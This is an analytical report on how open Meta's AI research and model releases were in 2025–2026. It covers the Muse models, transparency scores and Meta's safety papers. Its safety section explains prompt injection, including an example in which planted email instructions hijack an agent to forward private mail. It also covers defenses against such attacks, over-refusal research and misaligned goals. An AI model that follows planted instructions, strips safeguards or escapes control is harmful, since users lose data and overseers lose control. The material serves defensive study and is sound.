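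A paper on a single technique also reveals much less than an account of how a company trained its best model. It can describe the method in full without disclosing whether the company uses it. Meta could therefore publish more technique papers without becoming any more open about its main models. Full accounts of how such models are trained have become rare across the industry. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the developers of several of the most resource-intensive systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset size or training time.

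### The six mathematics papers

In October 2026 Meta published six papers that mathematicians wrote with help from the AI model Muse Spark. *Solving Open Research Problems Together* (2026) describes how they did it. Five of the papers answer questions that were open when the work began. The mathematicians used versions 1.1 and 1.2 of the model through Meta's ordinary chat site, without special research software. One group guided each project and another reviewed it, and the authors marked which passages were drafted mainly by people and which mainly by the AI.

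One of the papers is about whether an ellipsoid, a stretched or flattened sphere, can be fitted exactly to random points in a space of many dimensions. In two dimensions, this means drawing an ellipse around a fixed center so that it passes through every dot on a page. The paper proves that an exact fit very probably exists when the number of points is below about a quarter of the square of the number of dimensions, and almost certainly doesn't when it is above that. In 100 dimensions, the threshold would be roughly 2,500 points. What happens right at the threshold is still unknown. In August 2026, three other groups independently posted proofs of the same threshold, or of something very close to it, and Meta's team credits them.

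Another paper concerns waves in a model inspired by laser physics, in which one effect squeezes a wave inward while another spreads it out. It proves that waves with a certain symmetry and negative energy must collapse within a finite time, settling a question left open in 2015. Leonard Dinh chose the problem and supplied the key ideas, and Muse Spark worked through calculations, tried out arguments and helped revise the proof. A third paper disproves a 2024 conjecture about groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry.

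The mathematics here is about as open as research gets. Other mathematicians can check every step of a proof, whether a person or a model found it, and build on the result. They can also see roughly what the model contributed. Because the authors used the ordinary chat site, other mathematicians could try the same approach on their own problems.

A computer scientist learns much less from Meta's article. It describes how the mathematicians used Muse Spark but leaves out how Meta made the model good at mathematics, including what mathematics it learned from, how Meta rewarded correct reasoning during training, and how much computing power that took. In 2023, by contrast, FAIR's Segment Anything team described each stage of building its model.

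Meta lists the six mathematics papers among its research publications, so they would add to a simple count of the company's output for 2026, but AI researchers at other laboratories would not learn from them how to train a better model.

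## Whether releasing model weights counts as open research

The mathematicians did part of their work with Muse Spark 1.2, and on 15 October 2026 Meta released the weights of a version of that model. People who think Meta is still open will probably cite this release before any paper. How strongly it supports their view depends on what scientists can learn from a finished model when the company hasn't explained how it built it.

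### From Llama to Muse

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, following the pattern it had set with Llama 2. Anyone could download the weights under a license that Meta wrote itself. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models later reviewed Meta's disclosures about Llama 4 point by point. Its *Meta Transparency Report* notes that people had to go through a gated page to get the weights, but that this didn't seem to restrict access much. The license also let developers use Llama 4's outputs to improve other models.

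Meta's next model, Muse Spark, came out a year later, on 8 April 2026, and departed from Meta's earlier practice. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that Meta would not make the model's design or code public. Meta Superintelligence Labs had rebuilt its technology from scratch over nine months, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026), and had added a "Contemplating" mode that runs several sub-agents in parallel on one problem. Muse Spark did best on some health questions and on tasks that mix text with images, but *Life After Llama* reports that it fell short in coding and agentic work, so protecting a lead in coding would not explain why Meta closed the model.

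Three more closed versions followed within five months of the launch. In July, Zuckerberg presented Muse Spark 1.1 as part of a push for strong models "at very low cost". Fortune (2026) reported that the model still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one coding measure. Version 1.2 came out in August and version 1.3 on 2 September. By then Meta was selling access to its models, charging $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens for version 1.3, according to the reference page *Muse Spark 1.3*.

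Meta's prices for Muse Spark weaken Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that giving models away did not undercut the company's revenue. If businesses could run the model for free on their own machines, Meta might lose paying customers.

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open model, on 10 August under Apache 2.0, the permissive license that FAIR had used for the Segment Anything model, as NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* confirms. Meta's model card, which the Hugging Face user arpecious reproduces in *Optime 30B*, lists 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) and describes the model as distilled from Muse Spark. Meta built it for agents that run on a person's own computer, where they can access calendars and files without sending them anywhere.

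In a single week of October, Meta launched its best closed model and its largest open Muse model. *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (Meta, 2026), published on 12 October, calls the two Wonder models the company's most capable to date. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. Meta released the open model, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October.

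### Muse Spark Open and its license

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as Maverick, the larger of the two Llama 4 models Meta released. It uses only 42 billion of them, about a twentieth, for each token, so it can store a great deal with much less computation than if it used them all. The computer must still hold all 816 billion in memory, because the model may use different ones for the next token.

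Meta advertises that the model runs on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes and fit in the combined memory. At two bytes, a common format in research, they would need about 1.6 terabytes, too much for the two machines. Running the model at home this way therefore requires a fairly compact copy and two very expensive computers.

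Muse Spark Open is closely related to the closed versions but not identical to them. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by Meta's own PyTorch team, explains that the model builds on the August release, with extra safety training because people will run it without the safeguards Meta puts around its hosted models. The team adds that the open model shares a base model with version 1.3. Meta did not disclose version 1.3's size at launch, so the October release very probably revealed that size too.

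The license is narrower than Muse Glimmer's. Meta describes the Muse Model License as having "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free. "Many" implies that some developers can't, but Meta doesn't say in the announcement which ones, or whether eligibility depends on revenue, number of users or something else. Chen called the release a reversal of Meta's closed course "with conditions", which seems right. According to Mixpeek, a software company, the download on Hugging Face is also gated. These restrictions should matter little to a university scientist but more to a startup, which needs to know what it will owe Meta if its product succeeds.

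It is harder to say how far Muse Spark Open trails Meta's best closed model. Muse Spark Open was about two months old when Meta released its weights, and Meta had launched version 1.3 and Muse Wonder in the meantime. It is probably close to version 1.3 because the two share a base model, but there is no similar reason to think it is close to Muse Wonder. Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model, but that claim compares it with other companies' open models, not with Meta's closed ones.

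Meta may have chosen the two-month gap deliberately, since it released this model's weights about when the two-month lead that Zuckerberg prizes would have run out. If this is its policy, outsiders can expect Meta to release more weights, but only for models it has already replaced. With Llama 4, by contrast, people could download the best model Meta had launched.

### What Meta disclosed about each model

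The table compares the announcements of the two Muse Spark models with Stanford CRFM's record of Llama 4. The entries for the closed Muse Spark also use *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*, a systems-analysis.ru reference article that lists what Meta had not published by 10 July 2026.

| | Llama 4 (April 2025) | Muse Spark (April 2026) | Muse Spark Open (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Open, under Meta's license | Closed | Open, under Meta's license |
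| Architecture | Sizes, and enough code to rebuild the network | Size and details not published | Sizes, and a definition of the network in code |
| Training data | Amount and broad sources | No full inventory or total amount | Nothing in the announcement |
| Training method | Learned partly from a larger model, Behemoth; stages not disclosed | Rebuilt from scratch; design not public | Extra safety training added to version 1.2; no full account |
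| Evaluations | Benchmark scores, without the code and prompts to repeat them | Benchmark scores | Benchmark scores and a report on how Meta measured them |
| Code | For running the model, not for training it | Not public | For running and fine-tuning the model |

Meta has been more open about code for Muse Spark Open than it was for Llama 4. It has also explained its evaluations better and promised a fuller evaluation report. But in its October announcement, Meta disclosed less about training data than it had for Llama 4. It gave totals of about 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout and 22 trillion for Llama 4 Maverick, and named public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with its assistant among the sources.

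The PyTorch team mentions some of the tasks Meta used to train Muse Spark Open. These were real programming work, such as changes that span many files and long debugging sessions, and web browsing across several sites. This information is useful, but to reproduce the training, another laboratory would also need to know how many tasks there were, who wrote them and how Meta scored the model's attempts.

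### What scientists can do with the weights

Open weights let a researcher examine a model's internal workings. To learn how Muse Spark Open distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones, for example, she could give it a thousand of each, record the numbers inside the network, and look for a pattern that separates the two groups. She could then suppress that pattern and see whether the model stops refusing. With the closed version, she could send the same requests but would see only the replies.

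A researcher who has downloaded a model's weights can also retrain the model. Retraining can strip out the model's safeguards, so the only real way to test how well they hold is to try removing them. A company that hosts a closed model has good reason to block an account that keeps trying to break its safeguards, and it may not be able to tell whether the user is a scientist or a criminal. A researcher with downloaded weights doesn't need anyone's approval to run the experiment.

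Another benefit is that downloaded weights don't change. Meta launched four versions of Muse Spark between April and September 2026. By the time most journals could review a study of the hosted April version, Meta would have released a newer one, and if Meta retires a version, nobody outside Meta can repeat the study. Anyone who keeps a copy of Muse Spark Open can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model in 2030.

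Defenders of Meta's openness are right that these freedoms are substantial and that scientists can get them from a company that never publishes a paper. Readers of a good technical report on a closed model could learn how the model was made but could not check any of the report's claims.

The freedoms have practical limits. Running Muse Spark Open takes about a terabyte of memory, and retraining all of it takes several times more, which is beyond most university laboratories. Less demanding methods that adjust only a small number of added parameters may be within their reach. Muse Glimmer is about a twenty-seventh of the size and has a simpler license, so it may well be more useful for academic research, even though it got less attention.

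Results from Muse Spark Open also don't necessarily apply to the models most people use. Mixpeek points out that the weights behind Meta's hosted version are still closed and that Muse Spark Open is a separate release. The open model has had different safety training and runs without Meta's surrounding safeguards. A flaw found in it may or may not exist in the hosted version, and only Meta can check this properly.

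### What the weights don't reveal

A model's weights are the result of training and contain very little information about how it was done. Researchers who have only the weights can test the model's behavior, look for harmful effects and analyze its internal structure, but they can't repeat the training or work out why the developer's earlier attempts failed.

The problem is clearest when someone asks why a model is good at something. Muse Spark Open may be good at coding because of the programming tasks that the PyTorch team mentions, because of the code it was trained on earlier, or because it is very large. To find out, a scientist would train two models that are the same except for those tasks and compare them. That requires the data, the method and an enormous amount of computing power, and the weights cannot replace them. If Meta explained what it tried and what failed, other laboratories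 would learn more about this than they do from the weights.

Having versions of the model from different points in training would help researchers. Meta released Llama 4 both as a base model, pretrained to predict text, and as a version further trained to follow instructions. Researchers could compare the two to see what the instruction training had changed. The October announcement mentions only the finished Muse Spark Open, and without the base model it is much harder to find out what Meta's extra safety training did.

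Distillation is another difficulty, because Scout and Maverick learned partly from Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta reportedly stopped working on before releasing it. A laboratory with all of Llama 4's data and code would still lack the teacher. Muse Glimmer had the same problem when it came out in August, because its teacher, Muse Spark, was closed. The problem eased in October, when researchers could experiment with a model closely related to the teacher.

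Weights also can't settle a dispute over whether a model was trained on test questions. Meta denied having trained Llama 4 on them. The best evidence would have been a measurement of how much the training data overlapped with the tests, but Stanford CRFM found that Meta had not disclosed one. A researcher with the weights can check whether the model recites a test question word for word, which would be evidence that it was trained on that question, but a model that doesn't recite the question may still have been trained on it.

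For these reasons, many people object to calling models like these "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition, expects developers to list the training data that is public or available from third parties and to say where to get it. Stanford CRFM applied this test to Llama 4, and Meta failed it. Meta's October announcement uses the more accurate term "open-weight", but its PyTorch team still recommends the model as an open-source choice.

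### Meta's scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best independent measure of how much Meta discloses. It consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about how a company builds, tests and distributes its main model, each worth one point. Meta scored 54 in 2023, the highest of the ten companies in the first edition, then 60 in 2024 and 31 in 2025. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta went from first in 2023 to last in 2025 (Wan, Klyman et al., *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

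Meta itself filled in a report on Llama 4 for the 2025 edition of the index. Two members of the index team scored every answer separately, agreeing 89 percent of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. They then sent Meta the scores so that it could correct mistakes or add information. Meta had several chances to disclose more, but it answered many of the questions about data and training with "Not disclosed".

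Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025 partly because the questions changed. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 questions unchanged in 2025, wrote 55 new ones, and made several of the others harder. The average score also fell, from 58 to about 41, though the set of companies changed too. But harder questions can't explain why IBM, which answered the same new questions, rose from 64 to 95 while Meta's score fell.

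Meta's technical report on Llama 2 set out the kinds of harmful request the model should handle with care, but Wan and colleagues found nothing similar for Llama 4. Meta also stopped describing the stages of training and the instructions it gave to people who wrote training data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4. That omission alone probably lowered Meta's score considerably.

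Some of the scoring seems harsh. Meta got no points for energy use because it gave the power of its chips, 700 watts, and not the total energy. But it also published the training time, 7.38 million hours of chip use, so anyone can multiply the two figures to get roughly 5.2 million kilowatt-hours. Apart from IBM, Meta was also the only large American technology company in the index to give any figure for the environmental impact of training.

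A more serious limit is that the index gives one point for open weights, the same as for an organization chart. When asked how fast Llama 4 ran on particular hardware, Meta answered that any developer could measure this because the weights were available. It got no point because it had not published the figure. That is fair for an index of disclosure, but it shows how little the index rewards letting people find things out for themselves. If Meta had published the same documents and kept the weights closed, its score would have been only slightly lower, even though a scientist who studies the insides of models would have lost nearly everything useful to them.

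Wan and colleagues use "transparency" for public information and "openness" for access to at least the weights, and they find that the two are only loosely related. IBM, AI21 Labs, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek all release their weights, but the first two average about 81 points for transparency and the other three about 30. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, kept its weights closed and scored 72, more than double Meta's score.

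Meta's results on particular topics fit the table above. It earned three of the four points for information about the model, such as its size and structure, but only one of the five for the properties of the training data. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, so fear of competitors may not be Meta's only reason for withholding this information. IBM got every available point for disclosing how it built its model, which shows that a company can do it. But IBM had much less money at stake than Meta, since it estimated the cost of its model at about $10 million, and much more to gain from disclosure, since it sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying.

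The index is weak evidence about the 2025 reorganization because Wan and colleagues scored each company's main model as of May 2025, a month before Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs. The GenAI product group had built Llama 4 and decided what to publish about it. Meta therefore became much less forthcoming while it was still releasing its model weights, and before Wang's division existed. It is unclear exactly when the decline happened, because the 2024 edition scored Llama 2, the 2025 edition scored Llama 4, and no edition covered Llama 3. The 2025 edition also came out four months before the first Muse model.

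### What the October release changed

The claim that Meta's superintelligence effort is closed was accurate for its Muse models from 8 April to 10 August 2026, when Muse Glimmer came out. The release of Muse Spark Open also refutes a narrower claim, which could still be argued in September, that Meta would open only its small models. Zuckerberg had given some reason to expect this in 2025, when he wondered whether sharing very large models mainly helped competitors. Muse Spark Open is a very large model from the same family as the one in Meta's own products, and anyone can download it, including competitors.

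Two narrower claims are still accurate. Meta now keeps its most capable model closed, as it did with every Muse flagship from April 2026 to Muse Wonder. It also no longer explains how it builds its main models in as much detail as it once did. This second claim matters most for judging whether Meta still does open research, and Muse Spark Open does almost nothing to change that lack of detail. By the standard FAIR set with Segment Anything, the October release is valuable to researchers but is not itself open research.

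The sceptics predicted that Meta would release more weights while publishing less about how it trains its models. The first part has come true since August 2026. Meta also published less about training Llama 4 than Llama 2, but a fair test for the Muse models would be whether it publishes a full technical report on version 1.2 once its newer models have made that version's methods obsolete.

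## What happened to research on AI safety at Meta

Meta has not fully explained the extra safety training it gave Muse Spark Open. A full explanation would have counted as safety research because other developers could have used it. Even careful testing of a company's own models can add little to what others know about making AI safe.

### Tools for people who used Llama

Before the 2025 reorganization, Meta's best-known safety work consisted of tools for developers who had downloaded Llama. In December 2023 the company started Purple Llama, a collection of free tools and tests. CyberSecEval measures how often a model writes insecure code and how readily it helps with cyberattacks. Llama Guard is a language model that classifies prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Meta later added Prompt Guard, which looks for attempts to hijack a model, and Code Shield, which catches insecure code. LlamaFirewall,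 released in spring 2025, coordinates such protections for AI agents.

Meta had a practical reason to give these tools away, since it couldn't filter requests to copies of Llama running on other people's machines.

The tools deal mainly with people who misuse or trick a model. Meta published comparatively little on misaligned goals, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, or on loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

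FAIR also studied whether models are reliable. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether 20 leading language models would decline to answer when they should, for example when a question rested on a false premise or had no known answer. Across 20 data sets, they found that training a model to reason made it worse at declining, by 24 percent on average. They released the code. The paper dates from June 2025, so FAIR did this work before it joined MSL.

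Meta was moving safety staff closer to products well before Wang arrived. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team, which had broad responsibility for safety, and moved most of the members to generative AI products.

### Protecting agents from planted instructions

An AI agent that reads email or web pages may come across text written to hijack it, such as an order to ignore its instructions and send out a password. This attack is called prompt injection. *SecAlign* (2024), supported by a research partnership between Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, trained models to ignore such text.

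Each training example contains a trusted request, some data with a second request planted in it, and two possible answers. Suppose a user asks for a recipe and the data consists of the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. Training makes the model more likely to answer with an omelette recipe and less likely to write about yoga.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that this defense made larger models much worse at ordinary agent work. The training data always put the planted request at the end, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. When a user asked one such model to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, it gave an empty reply.

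The team, from FAIR and Berkeley, moved about half of the planted requests to the start of the data. They also switched to example answers the model itself had written before the training, so that it didn't have to learn another model's style at the same time. The table shows some of their results for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. AgentDojo, WASP and InjecAgent are standard tests for agents.

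| | No defense | Planted requests always at the end | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed (AgentDojo) | 59.8% | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary web tasks completed (WASP) | 62.2% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded (AgentDojo) | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Attacks that succeeded (InjecAgent) | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |

The model in the middle column was hard to hijack, but it failed at most of its ordinary AgentDojo tasks. With both changes, the model resisted nearly all the attacks and remained useful. It did better than the undefended model on AgentDojo but slightly worse on WASP, so the safer conclusion is that the defense does little harm to the model's usefulness. Chen and colleagues, who call the work an initial step rather than a solution, released their code and the weights of two defended models under licenses that allow commercial use.

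A success rate of 1.9 percent is still a problem if an attacker can keep trying. With 50 independent attempts at that rate, the attacker would have about a 62 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide for developers from 31 October, therefore starts from the position that nobody can yet reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. It asks developers to check an agent for three properties:

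- A: It processes input from sources that may be untrustworthy.
- B: It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent working on its own may have at most two of these in one session. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise it.

Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot, that manages a user's inbox. An attacker sends a spam message with instructions to collect the user's private emails and forward them. Email-Bot reads the spam (A), gathers the private emails (B) and sends them to the attacker (C). A developer can stop the attack by removing any one of these properties:

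- Without A, Email-Bot reads messages only from trusted senders, so it never sees the instructions.
- Without B, it runs in a test environment with no real emails to steal.
- Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person must approve each draft before it goes out.

Each of these makes the assistant less convenient, so a developer has to choose the one users will mind least. An agent can also change its permissions partway through a session. For example, it might browse the web with A and C, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems.

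A security blogger, in a 2025 post also titled *Agents Rule of Two*, welcomed Meta's plain admission that prompt injection remains unsolved, because some developers had until recently claimed they could fix it. Meta's guide contains no measurements of how well the rule works. Meta warns that a user might approve a harmful action without reading it, and that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

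The rule would also do little to protect against an agent that has bad goals without being misled by an attacker. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that reads only trusted material but can change live company systems. This agent satisfies the rule, but if its training had given it bad goals, it would have enough access to cause serious damage.

### Fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals

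A model can be too willing to help with harmful requests and also too quick to refuse harmless ones. For example, it might refuse to explain how to steal someone's heart because the question contains the word "steal". In October 2025, researchers from MSL and Johns Hopkins University posted *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025), a paper on reducing both problems at once.

The WaltzRL method uses two copies of a small Llama model. The first answers the user. The second judges whether the answer is unsafe or a needless refusal. If so, it writes advice that the first uses to revise the answer. Both are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a numerical reward for good results and becomes more likely to repeat the behavior that led to them.

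The first model scores 1 for an answer that is neither unsafe nor a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The second model's main reward is the score of the revised answer minus the score of the original. It is 1 if the advice turns a bad answer into a good one, 0 if the advice makes no difference, and −1 if it spoils a good answer. The second model gets this reward only if it also judged the original answer correctly. When Zhang and colleagues removed that condition, the second model became less accurate at spotting bad answers.

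The table gives averages over three tests with hostile prompts and two with harmless ones.

| System | Hostile prompts that got an unsafe answer | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| The same model with Llama Guard 4 | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| One model trained by reinforcement learning | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

Meta's own researchers reported that Llama Guard, one of the company's main safety tools, made the model safer but less helpful, because the system replaced everything it flagged with a refusal. WaltzRL did better on both safety and helpfulness, and its second model intervened on only 6.7 percent of ordinary requests, so it rarely slowed the system down.

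The improvement on refusals is less impressive than the average suggests, because nearly all of it came from one test, OR-Bench, where refusals fell from 45.3 to 9.9 percent. Some of the training prompts came from a larger version of OR-Bench. On the other test, refusals fell only from 6.0 to 5.4 percent. The safety result is stronger, because unsafe answers fell from 40.4 to 6.2 percent on a test that supplied no training prompts. The paper's front page has no link to code.

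In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If someone inserts the start of an unsafe line of reasoning, these models tend to continue it. The team, from MSL, Georgia Tech and IBM, inserted bad reasoning during training and rewarded the model when it recovered. Under this attack, one model gave safe answers to 45 percent of harmful requests before training, 79 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning and 99 percent after the new method. The code is public.

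Peng and colleagues also thank Meta's legal and policy team for reviewing and approving the work "on an accelerated timeline". This is rare evidence of who reviews papers at Meta, and these reviewers apparently helped the researchers publish quickly. It doesn't rule out that managers worried about competitors also play a part. The acknowledgment appears in a version from August 2026, so it is unclear whether the team approved the original paper or a revision.

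### Finding faulty reasoning inside a model

People can check a model's written reasoning for mistakes, but the text doesn't show what went wrong inside the network. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2025), researchers from FAIR, other parts of MSL and the University of Edinburgh asked whether a wrong step leaves a recognizable pattern in the network.

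They first replaced parts of a small Llama model with "transcoders", which do nearly the same calculations but use only a few features at a time. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as multiplication. For each reasoning step, the team mapped which features influenced one another and the output. They then summarized each map in numbers, such as how many features were active and how strongly, and trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

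Given one wrong and one correct step from arithmetic problems, the classifier would rate the wrong one as more suspicious about 92 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the best existing method tested and 50 percent for guessing. On school word problems, the figures were 70 percent for the classifier and 63 percent for the best alternative.

The team also corrected two of the model's errors by changing how active certain features were. Asked to work out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 but then multiplied the sum by 7 before adding the other 7. The researchers found that a feature associated with multiplication was unusually active at that point and set it to zero. The model then added the remaining 7 and got the right answer, 147. They fixed the other error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These fixes are evidence that the features helped cause the mistakes,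 though two cases don't amount to a general method.

Zhao and colleagues say that the method requires too much computation for everyday use. To catch 95 percent of the errors in word problems, it would also wrongly flag about 80 percent of the correct steps. A classifier trained on arithmetic did little better than chance on word problems. If the signs of an error differ this much between two kinds of mathematics, the method is far from being able to detect a model that hides its intentions.

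It is still the clearest example from this period of FAIR's old way of working. The team released the code, the labeled data and the transcoders, and anyone can download the Llama model they studied, so other scientists can repeat the whole experiment.

### A FAIR paper on superintelligence and openness

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, from December 2025, FAIR scientists Weston and Foerster argue against trying to build AI that improves itself without people. They would rather build AI that is good at doing research with people, from choosing a problem to running the experiments and analyzing what went wrong. They think this would be faster, because humans and AI currently have different strengths, and safer, because people could steer the work at every stage.

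It is a position paper and includes no experiment to test either claim. Weston and Foerster expect that this approach, if it succeeds, will also produce a system able to improve itself, so its safety depends on what people do along the way. A company that finds it can move faster without humans is the hardest case for their argument. They answer that AI isn't yet mature enough for this to work well, but that becomes less reassuring as AI improves.

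They also write that several industrial laboratories are moving away from open research. They agree with an earlier paper that companies should not use fears of misuse to justify secrecy when the real reason is competition, though they accept some limits on openness where it could cause harm. They don't name Meta, but readers would have had it in mind, among others. FAIR's scientists could evidently still publish this criticism two months after the layoffs and about three months after the extra review reportedly began.

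### Who does the work now

MSL has people working on alignment, the effort to make a model's goals and behavior match what people intend. Felix Binder, a member of its alignment team, studies the "psychology" and character of models, according to his profile on the site of MATS, a program that trains new safety researchers. He wants to shape a model's values early in training so that they last through the later stages. He also thinks about what people might owe to models. He leads a group of trainees called "MSL Deep Alignment", so Meta still has a link to researchers outside the company.

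Binder's subject is much closer to misaligned goals than Llama Guard was. But the profile cites Meta's safety report on Muse Spark for some of his work, and the research paper it mentions predates his time at Meta. If MSL publishes its findings on model character mainly in such reports, outsiders will learn how one model behaved but not necessarily how to train a better one.

Meta's *AI Research Scientist*, a job advertisement from the spring of 2026, advertises roles on a Safety Alignment team in MSL. This may be Binder's team. The people hired would design and test new alignment methods and build data sets for them. IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue* lists Yue, a former head of safety and standards at Scale AI, as a director at MSL, though a wiki is weak evidence of who holds a job.

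MSL also tests models for dangerous behavior before release, partly with methods developed elsewhere. University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* reports that Meta's scientists tested Muse Spark with PropensityBench, which researchers at Maryland and Scale AI developed with several other institutions. PropensityBench gives a model simulated access to dangerous tools and measures whether it chooses them, for example when it is short of resources or could gain more autonomy. Most safety tests instead measure what a model can do. PropensityBench's 5,874 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and AI systems that spread copies of themselves.

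In this case a university published the method and Meta benefited from it. That is a sensible way to test a model, but it doesn't add to Meta's own research output. The Information's *Inside Meta's Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming 'Hatch' AI Agent Won't Go Rogue* describes an "extensive effort" to make Meta's planned Hatch agent safe, but that work doesn't add to Meta's research output either unless Meta publishes what it learned.

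It is unclear how many people do safety work at MSL or how many safety researchers lost their jobs in October 2025. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which uses only public information, puts safety teams at under 5 percent of staff at the large companies it compares, and under 1 percent at the lowest. Because these teams are so small, a few arrivals or departures can matter a great deal.

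### The Virtue AI hires

In June 2026 Meta hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, three founders of the security startup Virtue AI, along with other members of their team. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reports that Virtue made tools that attack a company's AI systems to find weaknesses, block harmful behavior while the systems run, and manage how the company uses them. An internal memo called safe and trustworthy systems "foundational" as Meta built more capable agents.

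Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, who ran products and applied research, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, who still led FAIR that June. Meta therefore seems to have wanted Virtue's expertise mainly for its products and partly for basic research. Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, gives Song's title as vice president of AI research, a senior post for a security specialist.

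The arrangement lasted just over three months. On 2 October, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from the startup. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" and blamed clashing work styles. He added that MSL remained focused on safety, alignment and the risks of the most advanced AI.

Gold reads the departures as a sign that Meta is still working out its approach to AI safety. That is reasonable, but Stone's explanation could also be true, since a startup team may fit badly into a large company for reasons unrelated to safety. Meta had alignment staff before it hired the Virtue team, so losing the team doesn't mean it gave up safety research. But it lost senior people who could have argued for such research, and they left before they had time to complete much of it.

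### Whether Meta now does more or less safety research

The focus of Meta's safety research probably changed. Its earlier work was largely on tools that outside developers could put around Llama. The papers from the second half of 2025 are more about how to train a model to behave well or find out why it went wrong, and by 2026 MSL employed people to work on models' values. The evidence is only a handful of papers and job descriptions, though, and Meta continued the older kind of work with the Rule of Two.

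Meta's turn to closed models in April 2026 may have contributed to the change, because it gave Meta less reason to share its filters. Releasing Muse Spark Open should have restored some of that reason, because its users again need protections they can run themselves.

No public count shows whether the amount of safety research rose or fell. The Meta-SecAlign paper came out within weeks of MSL's creation, and the three papers with experiments from October came out at about the time of the layoffs, so most of the work on these four papers must have come before those changes. The paper by Weston and Foerster is the only one of the five that clearly came after the cuts, and it is a position paper, which takes much less time than a series of experiments. Safety research at FAIR probably declined, since the laboratory lost staff, but MSL's alignment team may have made up for it.

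The authors' affiliations are as unreliable a guide here as they are for FAIR's papers in general. Jason Weston is listed under MSL on the WaltzRL paper in October and under FAIR two months later. Two of his WaltzRL coauthors have only a note that they did the work at Meta, which suggests they had already left. One lead author on the paper about flawed reasoning now has an OpenAI address.

Competitors could use several of the methods in these papers, and a model that refuses fewer harmless requests is a better product as well as a safer one. Fear of helping competitors evidently did not lead Meta to block all such work. But the researchers used models that anyone could already download, so they revealed nothing about Muse. A paper on how Meta made Muse Spark safe enough to release would be a much harder test of Meta's willingness to share useful work, and it would help everyone else who releases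 open models.

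## What Meta's safety reports disclose about its own models

Meta comes closest to explaining how it made Muse Spark safe in a safety report of more than 150 pages. Such a report describes the severe risks a developer looked for in a model, how it tested for them, and why it decided the model was fit to release. Meta had not published even a technical report for Llama 4, so Meta Superintelligence Labs has disclosed far more about risk than Meta did before, although critics blame the lab for making Meta's research less open.

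### The rules Meta tests against

Meta published its first rules for deciding whether to develop and release a model, the Frontier AI Framework, on 3 February 2025. Meta and other AI companies had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to write such rules. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and sorted models into critical, high and moderate risk, according to TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky*. Meta would stop developing a critical-risk model, would not release a high-risk one, and could release a moderate-risk one.

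The next version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, came out on 7 April 2026, the day before Muse Spark. It adds a third area, loss of control. For each area, Meta lists "threat scenarios", or ways a catastrophe could happen. In one, a small group with little skill carries out complex biological work. In another, an AI system finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take a team of experts at least a month to find.

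Meta's framework covers an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, achievable only with general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It therefore excludes serious harms that build up slowly, which Meta says it addresses elsewhere.

| Risk before safeguards | What puts a model there | What Meta must do |
|---|---|---|
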